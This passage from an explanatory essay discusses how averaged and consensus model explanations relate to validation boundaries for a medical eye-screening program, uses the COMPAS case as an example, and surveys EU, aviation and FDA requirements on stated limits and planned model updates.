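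### Averages with their spread

Another option is to average the explanations and report how uncertain the average is. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026) does this for partial dependence profiles, which are curves that show a model's average output as one feature varies and the others keep their values in the data. The researchers trained many models with automated software, kept those within 5% of the best, and averaged their curves. To get an interval around the average, they repeatedly drew random samples of these models and recomputed the average for each sample.

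On synthetic data, where the true curves were known, the average curve was closer to the truth than the best model's curve in all 18 settings. In one noisy setting, the average distance from the truth fell from 0.232 to 0.150. This is good evidence for averaging when the aim is to learn about the world.

The average is a poor guide to any one model. The paper reports that, across its regression datasets, the best model's curve lay inside the interval at 71.6% of feature values. Sets of only two or three models raise this figure, because the interval stretches from one model's curve to another's and contains the best model almost automatically. The figure averages about 52% on the datasets with at least four good models and about 32% on the classification datasets. The interval shows how uncertain the average is, and individual models can lie far outside it. A team that wants to show how much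 models differ should also report the range of their curves.

The 5% tolerance was also loose for some tasks. On one dataset, the best model scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50, and all 13 models counted as near-optimal. An average over such a set includes models that have learned almost nothing.

### Whether a consensus describes the system in use

A validation boundary is a claim about one deployed system, and an explanation pooled across several models may not be true of that system. This is a valid objection to averaged explanations, unless the team deploys the combined model. If half the models use only bleeding and half use only deposit, the average explanation is wrong for every model.

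The objection is weaker against full consensus. If the deployed system is in the set, every statement that holds for all the models also holds for that system. The consensus may leave out much of what the system does, but everything in it is true of the system if the explanation method is faithful.

This guarantee does not hold when the deployed system is outside the set. Laberge and colleagues illustrate the problem with COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They had its scores but no access to the program, so they trained their own models to reproduce the scores. They compared a 22-year-old Black man whom COMPAS scored 6 out of 10 with a 54-year-old white man whom it scored 3. In their best model, race contributed to the gap. In some models that were almost as good, race had the opposite effect, and age mattered most in all of them.

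The result shows that the scores alone do not establish that race caused the gap. It does not show what COMPAS computes, because the stand-in models used seven features, while COMPAS takes 137 factors into account. Laberge and colleagues warn against treating their findings as facts about the program.

A team with access to its own system should therefore explain that system first, then use the other models to judge which parts of the explanation are likely to still hold after an update. The second step is difficult for neural networks. Laberge and colleagues can compute a consensus only for additive models, random forests and kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to stored examples. They suggest that teams with large neural networks train a few deliberately different models, but they leave the method to future work.

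### Letting tests set the boundary

Some of these difficulties disappear if we use direct tests to set the boundary and explanations only to choose where to test. Measuring performance with a test doesn't require an explanation to be faithful or two methods to agree. In the worked case, counting errors showed which rule was better, which the explanations could not have shown.

The main objection is that the team can't test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as glare or an earlier eye operation, produce 1,024 combinations. At 300 photographs per combination, the team would need 307,200, and some combinations may be too rare to collect. An explanation can help the team choose which to test. If it suggests that the program relies on deposit, photographs where glare hides the deposit should be among the first to test.

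This is a good reason to use explanations to plan tests, but it does not show that they can replace tests. If an explanation wrongly indicates that glare is harmless, and the team accepts photographs with glare without testing them, patients with the disease may go untreated. If an explanation wrongly indicates that glare is harmful, and the team excludes those photographs, a doctor has to read them instead. The second mistake is usually less serious and easier to correct, although it can also harm patients where no doctor is available.

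One explanation method can be enough to narrow a validation boundary until the team has test results, or to decide what to test next. To widen the boundary, the team needs test results from the area it wants to add. If it has enough of them, it does not need a second explanation method to support the error rate, though one may still point to a weakness the tests missed.

### What regulators ask for

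Regulators put more weight on stated limits and evidence of performance than on any particular explanation method. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only where applicable. For some high-risk uses, people affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of its main elements and the role the AI system played in it. The Act does not name a method for producing these explanations.

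In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in aviation. The agency asks developers to define the operational design domain, monitor whether a system's inputs stay within it, and provide explanations suited to the people who need them, such as pilots or accident investigators. The guidance covers systems that finish learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes these from systems that keep learning in use. Neither document is a binding regulation.

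When the FDA clears a medical device in the United States, the clearance includes the device's limits of use. For example, the clearance for each eye-screening program names a camera. In January 2025, the agency proposed broader guidance on AI devices. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should design, develop, deploy and maintain these devices. In early 2026, the FDA still listed the final version as guidance it planned to publish.

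The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that manufacturers submit before they change a device. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them, and FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. US law, however, lets a manufacturer make changes under an authorised plan without a new submission. Similarly, the EU's AI Act normally requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

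A plan of this kind could let the manufacturer test the premise about retraining. For the eye-screening program, it could require every retrained version to make fewer than a set number of errors on fresh photographs from inside the existing boundary. It could also set a separate minimum number of photographs for conditions such as glare.
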